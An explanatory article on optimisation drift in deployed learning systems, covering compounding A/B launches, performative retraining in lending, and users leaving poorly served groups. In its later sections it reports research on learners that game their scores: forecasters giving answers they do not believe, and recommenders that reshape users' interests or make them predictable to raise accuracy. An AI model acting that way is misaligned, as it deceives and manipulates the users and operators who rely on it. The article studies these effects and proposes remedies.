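# Optimisation drift in deployed learning systems: how sound local decisions change a system's character over time

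## What optimisation drift is

Optimisation drift is a slow change in a learning system's incentives, membership or priorities, caused by many decisions that each improve a chosen metric. These systems, such as search engines, news feeds, shop recommendations and chatbots, are in public use and keep learning from that use. Their operators constantly make small changes to them, accepting or rejecting each one by its effect on a target metric, such as clicks, approval ratings, revenue or the error rate. Every target metric leaves out something that the operator or the public cares about, called the unmeasured value, such as whether readers can trust what they find. If the accepted changes reduce the unmeasured value slightly on average, the system can be very different after two years, even though nobody chose that outcome and each change seemed right when it was made.

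Incentives drift when the system starts rewarding participants for something new. Suppose a recipe website ranks pages by how long readers stay. A cook who puts a long family story above the ingredients climbs the ranking, other cooks notice and do the same, and within a year most recipes open with a story, even though readers didn't ask for one.

The participant mix is the make-up of those who use, supply or contribute to a system. For example, a café owner turns the music up slightly whenever takings per hour improve. Customers who came to read stop coming. Those who stay like the music, so the next customer survey has better results than the last.

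The operator's own priorities can also change. A local newspaper, for example, displays a live count of readers per article on the newsroom wall. Editors glance at it for a while, then begin to base commissions and promotions on it. When the reporter who covered council meetings retires, nobody hires a replacement, even though the paper never decided that council meetings mattered less.

### How a deployed system changes

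A recommender (software that picks which videos, products or posts to show) logs what it displayed and what each user did next. *DIET* (2026), a paper on training such systems, reports that engineers usually train on these logs as they accumulate, and that each new model inherits the parameters, or learned numbers, of the one before. Retraining often runs on a schedule, which is daily for the recommender in the *TransX Technical Report* (2026). Because the old model influenced what users saw and clicked, its outputs help create the new model's training data, forming a feedback loop.

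New versions rarely go to everybody at once. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of engineers, found that several organisations release a model in stages, starting with test machines and ending with all customers. The stage that matters most here is the A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, a test of a new search feature usually begins with 0.1% of people, and analysts then compare measures such as clicks, abandoned queries and the time people take to click.

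Then somebody decides whether to launch. Large firms use standing rules for this, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes several from practice at Netflix. The simplest rule is to launch whichever version does best on the main business outcome. A firm may also require statistical significance, judge by a faster proxy for the main outcome, or add guardrail metrics, which block a launch if, say, the app crashes more often. People still use judgement as well as rules, and at Google engineers, analysts, and legal and privacy experts review the results.

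There are many such decisions. Google counted 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches in Search in 2023, about thirteen launches a day. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months.

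Some of this work no longer needs a person at each step. *CORAL* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts a large video service's recommender on a fixed cycle. The agent applies each new setting directly to the live system and reads the A/B result before proposing the next. The system in *AutoLR* (2026) has generated changes that went through A/B tests and reached production launch reviews. If such tools spread, operators will probably make more small changes and look less closely at each.

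The individual steps are tiny. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, puts the typical improvement to a key metric at 0.1% to 2%. It gives the example of the relevance team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where several hundred people aim to raise a single metric by 2% a year. That 2% is the sum of the effects of everything they launch. Bing therefore routinely adds up its gains in that metric, but a quantity outside the metric has no yearly total unless somebody decides to keep one.

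### Two hundred small launches

Suppose an operator makes 200 launches, and each raises the target metric by 0.1% and lowers an unmeasured value by 0.05%. The effects compound:

target metric: 1.001²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.221, a rise of about 22%

unmeasured value: 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, a fall of about 9.5%

Suppose the operator does check the value in every test, perhaps with a user survey, at a standard error of 0.2%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a test's estimate. A true loss of 0.05% is a quarter of that. By convention, an analyst reports a loss only when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors below zero, which here is about −0.39%. That would happen in roughly 4% of the tests, only slightly more than the 2.5% expected from changes with no effect. In about 40% of the tests, the value would appear to have gone up. To detect a loss of this size four times out of five,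 the operator would need a standard error of about 0.018%. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so each test would need about 125 times as many users.

A guardrail does little to prevent small losses. The launch rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) uses a non-inferiority test to check whether the new version is worse on guardrail metrics by more than a tolerated margin. A loss of 0.05% is well within a margin of, say, 0.5%, however many users take part.

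However, averaging the results of the same 200 tests can reveal the loss. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of only 0.014%, and the average loss is three and a half times that. A long holdout (a random group that stays on the old version) would measure the total loss more directly.

A standard error of 0.2% would also hide a gain of 0.1%, so the example assumes that the operator measures the target metric much more precisely than the value. This is realistic, because firms tend to choose targets that are easier to measure than the values they leave out. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) explains that the outcomes firms care about in the long term are often slow and noisy, so firms decide by quicker or more easily measured substitutes.

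The example's assumption of a steady loss is the part most open to dispute. Some real launches help the unmeasured value, and if they balance the harmful ones, nothing drifts. Drift requires accepted changes to be harmful on average, which seems likelier once a team has used up the ideas that improve both quantities. Practitioners have some reassuring evidence on a related question, whether a change's short-run results match its long-run results. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for a change to help a metric in the short run and hurt it in the long run, and in 200 tests at Netflix the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But this evidence covers one change at a time, and the paper expressly leaves out methods for estimating the combined effect of many changes. The exceptions also cluster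 around content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group after three months, so a team judging the change on watch time at three weeks would have rejected it.

The 22% gain may also be overstated. Launch rules favour tests in which chance made the new version look better than it was, so launched changes tend to do less than their tests suggested. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Rewarding Noise*, a study from Amazon, Kessler (2026) argues that incentives make it worse, because product teams get credit for measured impact and can get more of it by running many imprecise tests and launching the lucky ones. The proposed remedy is to discount each estimate according to its noise. If the average idea has no effect, the measured effect is multiplied by σ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ is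 the spread of true effects and τ is the standard error of the test. With σ at 0.1% and τ at 0.2%, the fraction is one fifth, so an apparent gain of 0.5% counts as 0.1%. After one busy part of Amazon's service adopted this scoring in 2024, launches fell by more than half, yet Kessler estimates that the value of testing there rose by about 60%. New launch criteria were introduced at the same time, so the scoring may not explain the whole increase. Still, when changes launch because of luck, the system loses unmeasured value without getting the gains the tests predicted.

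### Data drift and design errors

Engineers use the term data drift for changes that originate outside the system. A heatwave changes what people search for, or a competitor closes and its customers arrive, and a model that fitted last year's data fits this year's less well. Retraining on fresh data is then a sensible remedy. In optimisation drift, the operator's own updates cause the change, and retraining fits the model more closely to the situation those updates created. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that the operator had frozen the system. Whatever would have changed anyway is data drift. Most real services show a mixture of the two. Sigerson and colleagues, for example, mention both the arrival of new users and algorithms that evolve through the data they collect, even when no engineer changes them.

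A single design error also differs from drift in that someone can find the faulty change and reverse it, whereas reversing any one of the 200 launches recovers only 0.05%. Errors also tend to be big enough to trigger an alert. In 2012 a Bing developer tested a longer headline for advertisements, and within hours the system raised an alert that revenue was too high, which usually means a bug. In this case the 12% gain was real, and worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) also use methods suited to identifiable faults. They watch live metrics, look for groups of users whom the model serves badly and patch the failures they find.

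### Kahn's railway and Goodhart's law

The idea that sensible small choices can add up to an unwanted large one is much older than recommenders. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, named it "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the railway was the only reliable way into the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers, who had only ever decided how to make one trip at a time. Kahn proposed asking every resident how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the pledges exceeded what people actually spent on fares, the market had failed to reflect what they wanted. Kahn suspected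 that the pledges would have been higher.

Travellers' choices also changed the options available later. Kahn, in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, traced how the car and the aeroplane drew passengers from the railways, which then struggled to attract capital and good managers. Service got worse, so driving became the more reasonable choice for the next traveller.

The parallel with a platform is close, but a platform's operator has less excuse for overlooking the large decision. At Ithaca, thousands of travellers made the small decisions and had no way to meet and discuss the large one. A platform's operator makes all the launch decisions itself and keeps the records, so it could ask at any time whether it would trade 9.5% of the unmeasured value for a 22% gain on the metric. It might say yes, since drift is not bad by definition.

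Goodhart's law is about the metric. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later reformulation, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

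This can happen in at least four ways, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The metric may track the goal only loosely (regressional). For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players and misses better ones. Hard optimisation may push the system into a range where the old correlation no longer holds (extremal). The metric may correlate with the goal without causing it (causal). For example, a team sees that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises day-7 activity but breaks its link to day-60 activity. Other parties may also learn the metric and exploit it for their own ends (adversarial).

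*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two outcomes of pushing a metric too far. Under the weak law, pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, while under the strong law it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often the two differ by a very large amount.

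Across the 200 launches, the metric and the value trade off at a fixed rate and no correlation breaks down, so the drift there does not depend on Goodhart's law. The law adds a reason why the rate may get worse as optimisation continues.

Optimisation drift can also involve several actors, and this version fits a large firm best. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls it accidental steering. In the simplest model, the metric and the goal rise together up to a threshold *a*, beyond which further gains in the metric harm the goal. Actor *i* can push the metric by α*ᵢ*. Every α*ᵢ* is smaller than *a*, but their sum is larger. If the threshold is 1 and ten teams push by 0.2 each, the first five together do no harm, but the sixth starts the damage by making the same push as the others. Manheim compares this to overfishing,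 where each fleet sees only its local waters and the stock collapses across all of them. In a platform company, the teams for ranking, notifications and advertising are in a similar position. Each tests its change against the current version, which already contains the other teams' changes, so no team's test measures the combined effect.

### Was any single decision wrong?

Calling a change optimisation drift implies that no single decision was to blame, which can be false. A company may have launched a harmful change against the advice of its own staff and later described the harm as an unforeseeable side effect. An account of a suspected case therefore needs to establish what the operator optimised, what changed, how anyone found out, and whether any single decision was wrong given what was known at the time. A bad outcome alone does not show that a decision was wrong. That depends on the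 information the decision-makers had or could easily have had, such as test results, earlier experiments and warnings from colleagues.

By this standard, none of the 200 launches was wrong when the operator made it. The rule behind them is easier to fault, because it let the operator count any loss too small to detect as zero. But if an analyst had added up the first 120 surveys and circulated the total, a decline of about 6%, the operator would have needed a better justification for the remaining 80 launches than their individual test results.

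## Retraining a model on data it has changed

Unlike a launch, drift from scheduled retraining can happen without anyone's approval. It happens when a model's predictions change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank then trains its next model on the result. Some performative predictions defeat themselves, as when an app recommends a road because it is clear and drivers then fill it.

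Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can stay right after publication, but they gave no efficient way to find such a forecast. In practice, operators of learning systems collect the new outcomes and retrain.

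### What retraining minimises

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. A model's average loss on the data it produces itself is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining minimises something else. Each round takes the data that the last model produced and finds the model that fits them best:

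θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

In the first formula, θ affects both the loss and the data, while in the second, the data are fixed before the search for a better θ begins. A model is a stable point if a round of retraining that starts from it returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, so finding it means judging each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

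### A lending example

Suppose a bank predicts one default rate, θ, for all its borrowers, and charges more when θ is higher. The true chance of default is

0.1 + 0.5θ

The 0.1 is the share of borrowers who would default if the bank predicted no risk and charged nothing for it. The 0.5 is the strength of the feedback. Each extra percentage point of predicted risk makes loans expensive enough to raise the actual default rate by half a point.

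The bank starts by predicting 0.10, perhaps because 10% of its early borrowers defaulted when it charged nothing for risk. At the new price, 15% default, so retraining gives 0.15. The next two rounds give 0.175 and 0.1875. Each round halves the remaining gap to 0.20, where the prediction settles because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

The model is now perfectly calibrated, because it predicts that 20% will default and 20% do. But this is twice the 10% default rate found when θ is 0, and the bank's own prices caused the increase. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would not detect it.

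Squared error gives a similar result, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable point, a fifth of borrowers default, each with an error of 0.8² = 0.64, and the rest repay, each with an error of 0.2² = 0.04, so the average is 0.16. When θ is 0, a tenth of borrowers default, each with an error of 1, and the rest have no error, so the average is 0.10. The model with θ = 0 is wrong about the average borrower but still has the smaller error, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. For any θ, the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.3θ. The optimum is therefore θ = 0, and every retraining moves the model further from it.

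Each retraining would still have passed a test on past data:

| Prediction θ | Error on the previous model's data | Error once in use | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.100 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.130 | 15% |
| 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.145 | 17.5% |
| 0.175 | 0.1444 | 0.1525 | 18.75% |
| 0.20 (stable) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 20% |

The model that predicts 0.15, for example, has an error of 0.1275 on the old data, against 0.130 for the model it replaces, but its error rises to 0.145 once it is in use. An A/B test would have revealed the problem, because borrowers given the 0.15 model would have defaulted more often than those left on the 0.10 model. But the test would have to run until loans went bad, and a bank that retrains every month would have replaced the model several times by then. Given what the bank knew, the first retraining is hard to fault, but the third is easier to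 criticise because defaults had by then risen after every increase in the prediction.

The example assumes that the bank has unlimited data and makes one prediction for everybody, and that defaults respond immediately and linearly to that prediction. It also assumes that the same people apply at every price, though in reality some would go to another lender. The feedback strength of 0.5 is invented. The optimum here minimises squared error rather than maximising profit, and no lender would choose it, because a bank that set θ to 0 would bear a 10% default rate and charge nothing for it. The example shows only that a model can fit its own data perfectly even when a model that looks less accurate would have left borrowers better off.

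### When retraining settles down

The gap halved each round because the feedback was weaker than the prediction that caused it. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version, which needs three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε: if two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
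- Smoothness, β: the slope of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the model or in the data point.
- Strong convexity, γ: the loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

because each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, which gives the halving. With a feedback strength of 1.2, the predictions would run 0.10, 0.22, 0.364, 0.537 and upward until the bank predicted that everybody would default, and everybody did.

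Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using a real credit-scoring dataset. Simulated applicants changed the features they could, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer to the current model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but failed to converge when they could change a lot.

The condition fails when a decision depends on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold get extra help. A tiny change in the prediction can move a student across the threshold and sharply change their real chance. In the extreme case, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most one half and 0 whenever it is higher. A model retrained on only the latest data then alternates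 forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that just past the threshold where the condition fails, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with many players, a problem that probably has no efficient method. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by accepting a mixture of models. Their result covers any "no-regret" learner, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the operator picks at random among all the models such a learner has deployed, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. In the alternating example, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest data brings the prediction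 close to one half, which is also the optimum there.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead penalises large predictions. In the paper's basic setup, the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a feedback term proportional to the prediction. In the lending example these are 0.1 and 0.5θ. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining converges whenever the feedback strength is below 1 + δ. A penalty of 0.5 would hold the bank's prediction at 0.10 and defaults at 15%. The model would no longer be calibrated, but fewer people would default. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can also eliminate the stable points worth finding.

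The most practical result in Hardt's paper is that an operator can calculate the feedback strength from three successive models. The bank's predictions rose by 0.05 and then by 0.025, so the feedback strength is 0.025 / 0.05 = 0.5. Subtracting half of the first prediction from the second gives 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, the default rate without any feedback. After two retrainings, the bank could therefore have calculated where its predictions would settle and how many defaults they were causing. The calculation fails if outside conditions change between rounds, as they usually do in credit markets. The operator of a live system then needs other ways to separate the changes the system causes from those it doesn't.

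The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on their own output. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh text from the real source, Hardt's formula implies that the gap between the model and that source shrinks by 10% a round, to about 12% of its original size after twenty rounds. If the developer keeps all the old data in a growing pool, the gap shrinks far more slowly, and the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Both figures assume unlimited data in each round, so they exclude the sampling errors that can also degrade such models.

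### How good is a stable point?

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable point and an optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The two are therefore close when feedback is weak. But in the lending example, where the limit is 0.5, the actual distance of 0.2 is enough to double the default rate.

Perdomo gives a more extreme example. Suppose the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction when the prediction is one half or lower, and one point below it when the prediction is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between one half and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, and the forecast is stable. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. A forecast of 0 would make the event very unlikely and a forecast of 1 would make it almost certain, so either would have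 an error of 0.01.

The optimum is best only by the loss function, so an operator who cares which outcome occurs has to include that in the loss. If the event is a loan default, the forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally good by squared error, although almost everyone repays under the first and almost everyone defaults under the second. In the lending example, the optimum happened to suit borrowers because a low prediction meant a cheap loan.

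Hardt is more optimistic about stable points. Even if 90% of a click depends on where a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, suitably normalised retraining will eventually rank items by quality. But this relies on the feedback being about equally strong for every item. If it varies, each item's stable prediction is its signal divided by one minus its own feedback strength. For example, one group of borrowers might have an underlying default rate of 10% and a feedback strength of 0.8, perhaps because they have no savings to cover a more expensive loan. Their stable prediction is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. A second group with an underlying rate of 15% and a feedback strength of 0.5 ends at 30%. The safer group now looks riskier, and its repayment record matches the prediction. This is one way retraining can reach the "suboptimal, and potentially unfair stable point" that *When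 Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns about.

A bank could avoid much of this by forecasting the default rate separately for each interest rate it might charge. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends this approach of forecasting the outcome for each action that might follow. If the prediction affects borrowers only through the interest rate, and nothing else influences both the interest rate and default, these estimates stay true whatever the bank predicts. The bank could then see that raising the interest rate causes defaults and decide how many more to accept. It would need data on similar borrowers at different interest rates, which usually means varying some rates at random.

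### Does a learner gain by changing its data?

The drift described so far is a by-product of fitting the latest data. A learner that could take its own influence into account would have an incentive to use it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that aims only for the best expected score, under rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. When they do, the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. In the lending example, such a forecaster would report 0 while expecting 10% to default. Ordinary retraining leads to honest forecasts because it takes the data as given.

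Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether real learning algorithms stay within that limit. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own input data. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable. Krueger et al. call an incentive present when a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner would not learn that behaviour however long it trained.

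In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast is zero for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the learner half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should defect. A learner fails either test if it accepts a worse result now for a better one later.

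Learners trained in the ordinary way, by small corrections after each step, almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop of meta-learning, which uses results from several learners to adjust how they learn. Their method, population-based training, runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The measure of success had not changed, but the outer loop compared learners after their earlier actions had taken effect, so it favoured those that had made their own situation easier.

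Failures also occurred without meta-learning's outer loop. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs of the second test, even though it too was set to ignore the future. The learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the better rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's changes goes to another learner. In both tests it reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top. In that simulation, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than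 ordinary training and changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the shift in interests into the simulation, so their finding is that the outer loop made it larger.

Running A/B tests and launching the winners is also an outer loop. Each version usually keeps the same users for the length of a test, so a version scores better if it makes its users easier to predict. This can happen even if no engineer intends it and the model's own training takes no account of the future. Moving users between versions every day would weaken the effect, but it would also hide real long-term benefits.

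### Recommenders that shift preferences

Users of recommenders may be able to limit such shifts themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a service that maximises engagement and users whose opinions move with what they consume. In the model, users who know about this influence can prevent or limit the shift by consuming less, either steadily or in response to changes in their opinions, and still get some value from the service. The evidence is mathematical and numerical, with no real users. Many people may not be so careful in practice. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), which studies similar behaviour on services that draw on social networks, cites findings that users tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random.

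*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a recommender system can move users' preferences from those they would have developed under a baseline. It measures this distance at each step and caps both the distance for any single step and the total over a period. An operator that can't observe preferences directly can compare what people choose in a fixed situation. For slow drift, the cap on the total is the important one. The choice of baseline matters just as much, because an operator that always compares a new version with the current one restarts the total from zero at every launch.

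## How a service loses the users it serves worst

The lending example left out people who go elsewhere when they get a bad deal. After they leave, the next model learns from those who remain, so retraining can change who uses the service even if nobody who stays behaves differently.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They started from speech recognisers that work well overall but badly for people with minority accents. They use the term "representation disparity" for a low average error combined with a high error for a small group. It arises because a small group contributes little to the average that training minimises. The disparity can grow because badly served users stop using the service and no longer supply data.

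The model follows each group from one period to the next:

Nₖ(t+1) = Nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Nₖ(t) is the number of users from group *k*, and Rₖ is the current model's average error on them. The retention function ν gives the fraction who stay, which falls as the error rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each period the operator retrains the model on its current users, without knowing which group anyone belongs to.

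### Two groups and one setting

Suppose a news app must choose one mix of short and long articles for everybody. Group A wants only short ones (θ = 0) and group B only long ones (θ = 1). The error is the squared distance from what a group wants, so it is θ² for A and (1 − θ)² for B. If *b* is B's share of users, the average error is

(1 − b)θ² + b(1 − θ)²

which is lowest at θ = b. Retention is 1 minus half the group's error, and 50 people join each group per period.

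With 600 users in A and 400 in B, the app sets θ to 0.4. A's error is 0.16, so 92% of A stay, while B's error is 0.36, so 82% of B stay. After newcomers join, A has 602 users and B has 378. B's share has fallen from 40% to 38.6%, so retraining moves θ further from what B wants.

| Period | Group A | Group B | B's share (and θ) | B's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40.0% | 0.360 | 0.240 |
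| 1 | 602 | 378 | 38.6% | 0.377 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 607 | 357 | 37.0% | 0.397 | 0.233 |
| 12 | 830 | 181 | 17.9% | 0.674 | 0.147 |

Each retraining minimised the average error for the users at the time, so by that metric none of them was wrong. The operator's other figures would not have caused much alarm either. Total users dip to 937 in period 6 but reach 1,011 by period 12, more than at the start. By then the average error has fallen by more than a third, partly because many of the people with the largest errors have left. Newcomers keep B from vanishing, and it levels off near 100 people, about half of whom leave each period. The operator could easily have found the cause by asking people who cancelled what they had wanted to read.

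### Why an even split does not last

B started as a minority, but the same thing can happen to groups of equal size. With 400 people in each group, θ is 0.5, both errors are 0.25 and 50 people leave each group as 50 join, so nothing changes. If chance instead gives A 410 users and B 390, A's lead grows from 20 to 22.5 after one period. With equal retention rates, the lead would have shrunk by 12.5%, because A would have lost more people than B while the same number joined each group. But θ moves towards A, and the resulting difference in retention adds 25% to the lead, so the lead grows by 12.5% a period while it is small.

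Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition. An even split with equal errors is unstable if the effect of the user mix on each group's error, measured at the balance point, exceeds

(1 − ν) / (−ν′/K)

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function and K the number of groups. In the example the effect is 1 and the limit is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. For a model that minimises absolute instead of squared error, no retention function makes an even split stable, because the best θ jumps to A's favourite as soon as A has a majority of one.

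In the news app example, no users leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving abroad or losing interest in news. Adding such departures can reverse the result, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups, then replace a larger share of users each period. If more than 12.5% of each group left anyway, the even split would be stable and a chance lead would fade. At 8%, the even split is still unstable, and the app settles at 500 users from A and 125 from B. The model's prediction therefore depends on what share of departures is due to bad service, which few operators know.

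The drift can also take a long time to show. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, the model began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of 1,000 users. In most runs, its accuracy for one group collapsed only after about 300 rounds. In the run they illustrate, that group had almost disappeared from the data by round 500.

### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

The remedy in the same paper is distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the data as they are. Robust training considers every way of reweighting the data within a set distance, and minimises the worst average that any of these reweightings gives. A badly served group has large errors, so the worst reweighting counts it more heavily, although nobody has labelled its members. The operator has to supply only a lower limit for the size of the smallest group. In practice,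 training minimises

E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]

so it ignores errors below a threshold η and gives large ones extra weight. If the limit on group size is right, the worst-case average is at least as high as any group's own average, and keeping it low protects them all.

In the news app, robust training would set θ to 0.5. With 600 users in A and 400 in B, the average error would be only slightly higher, 0.25 instead of 0.24, and the app would keep B. But both groups would eventually settle at 400 users, for a total of 800, whereas under ordinary retraining the total passes 1,000 and keeps growing because A is so well served. An operator that judged robust training by total users would therefore reject it.

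In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) object that such remedies are short-sighted because they choose the best model for one period at a time. They also note that every group could dwindle to nothing without any disparity between groups. They propose planning the whole sequence of models to keep as many people as possible from every group. This requires a good model of how users respond, and they tested the method only in a simulator because trials on real users are often too costly.

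Hashimoto and colleagues did test a text autocomplete system with people. They trained versions of it on mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the African-American share ranging from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten tweets from one of the two sets with the system's help. A thousand of them rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers put these answers into the retention equation because a live trial over many periods would have been too expensive. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other set.

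This is good evidence that the training method changes how people rate the service, but weaker evidence about whether they would leave it. The researchers assigned the workers tweets to type regardless of the workers' own dialect, and workers who said they would stop using the system didn't have to act on it. Robust training also has a weakness in open systems because it gives extra weight to any data with large errors, which may come from a neglected minority or from someone submitting nonsense.

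### The reason for leaving

Operators often try to treat groups equally by equalising some statistic, such as the approval rate. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that this helps only if the statistic matches people's reason for leaving. They use the same retention equation for two groups. If retention rates settle at π_A and π_B, the ratio of A's users to B's tends to

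(b_A / b_B) · (1 − π_B) / (1 − π_A)

Small differences in retention therefore become large differences in size. If groups A and B gain new users at the same rate, but A retains 95% of its users and B retains 90%, A eventually becomes twice as large as B.

When errors drive people away, a rule that equalises the error across two groups keeps their sizes in proportion to the number of new users each attracts. Zhang and colleagues prove that three other rules generally don't: using the same cutoff for both groups, equalising their rates of positive decisions, and equalising their false positive rates. Under each rule, once a group's share of users starts to fall, it keeps falling. In simulations, a group could end up as a small minority even when it attracted more new users than the other.

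But equal error is the wrong rule if people leave for reasons other than errors. Suppose a lender makes mistakes on 10% of applicants in both group A and group B, but approves 80% of A and 60% of B. If half of those it rejects never return, the lender keeps 90% of A and 80% of B, and A ends up twice as large. Equalising approval rates would keep the groups the same size, but the lender might then make more bad loans.

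Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about dating services in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*. Dividing exposure fairly keeps users only if it happens to give each of them what they need to stay, which varies from person to person. They recommend estimating how much one more match would raise each user's chance of staying, then ranking profiles by the total gain for both people.

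### When users can choose another service

So far, people who leave the service have disappeared from the model. The result may be much better if they can join a competitor instead. Suppose there are two news apps, with θ at 0.4 and 0.6. Group A moves to the app at 0.4 and group B to the one at 0.6. When each app retrains on its new users, its θ moves to exactly what that group wants, which is 0 for A and 1 for B.

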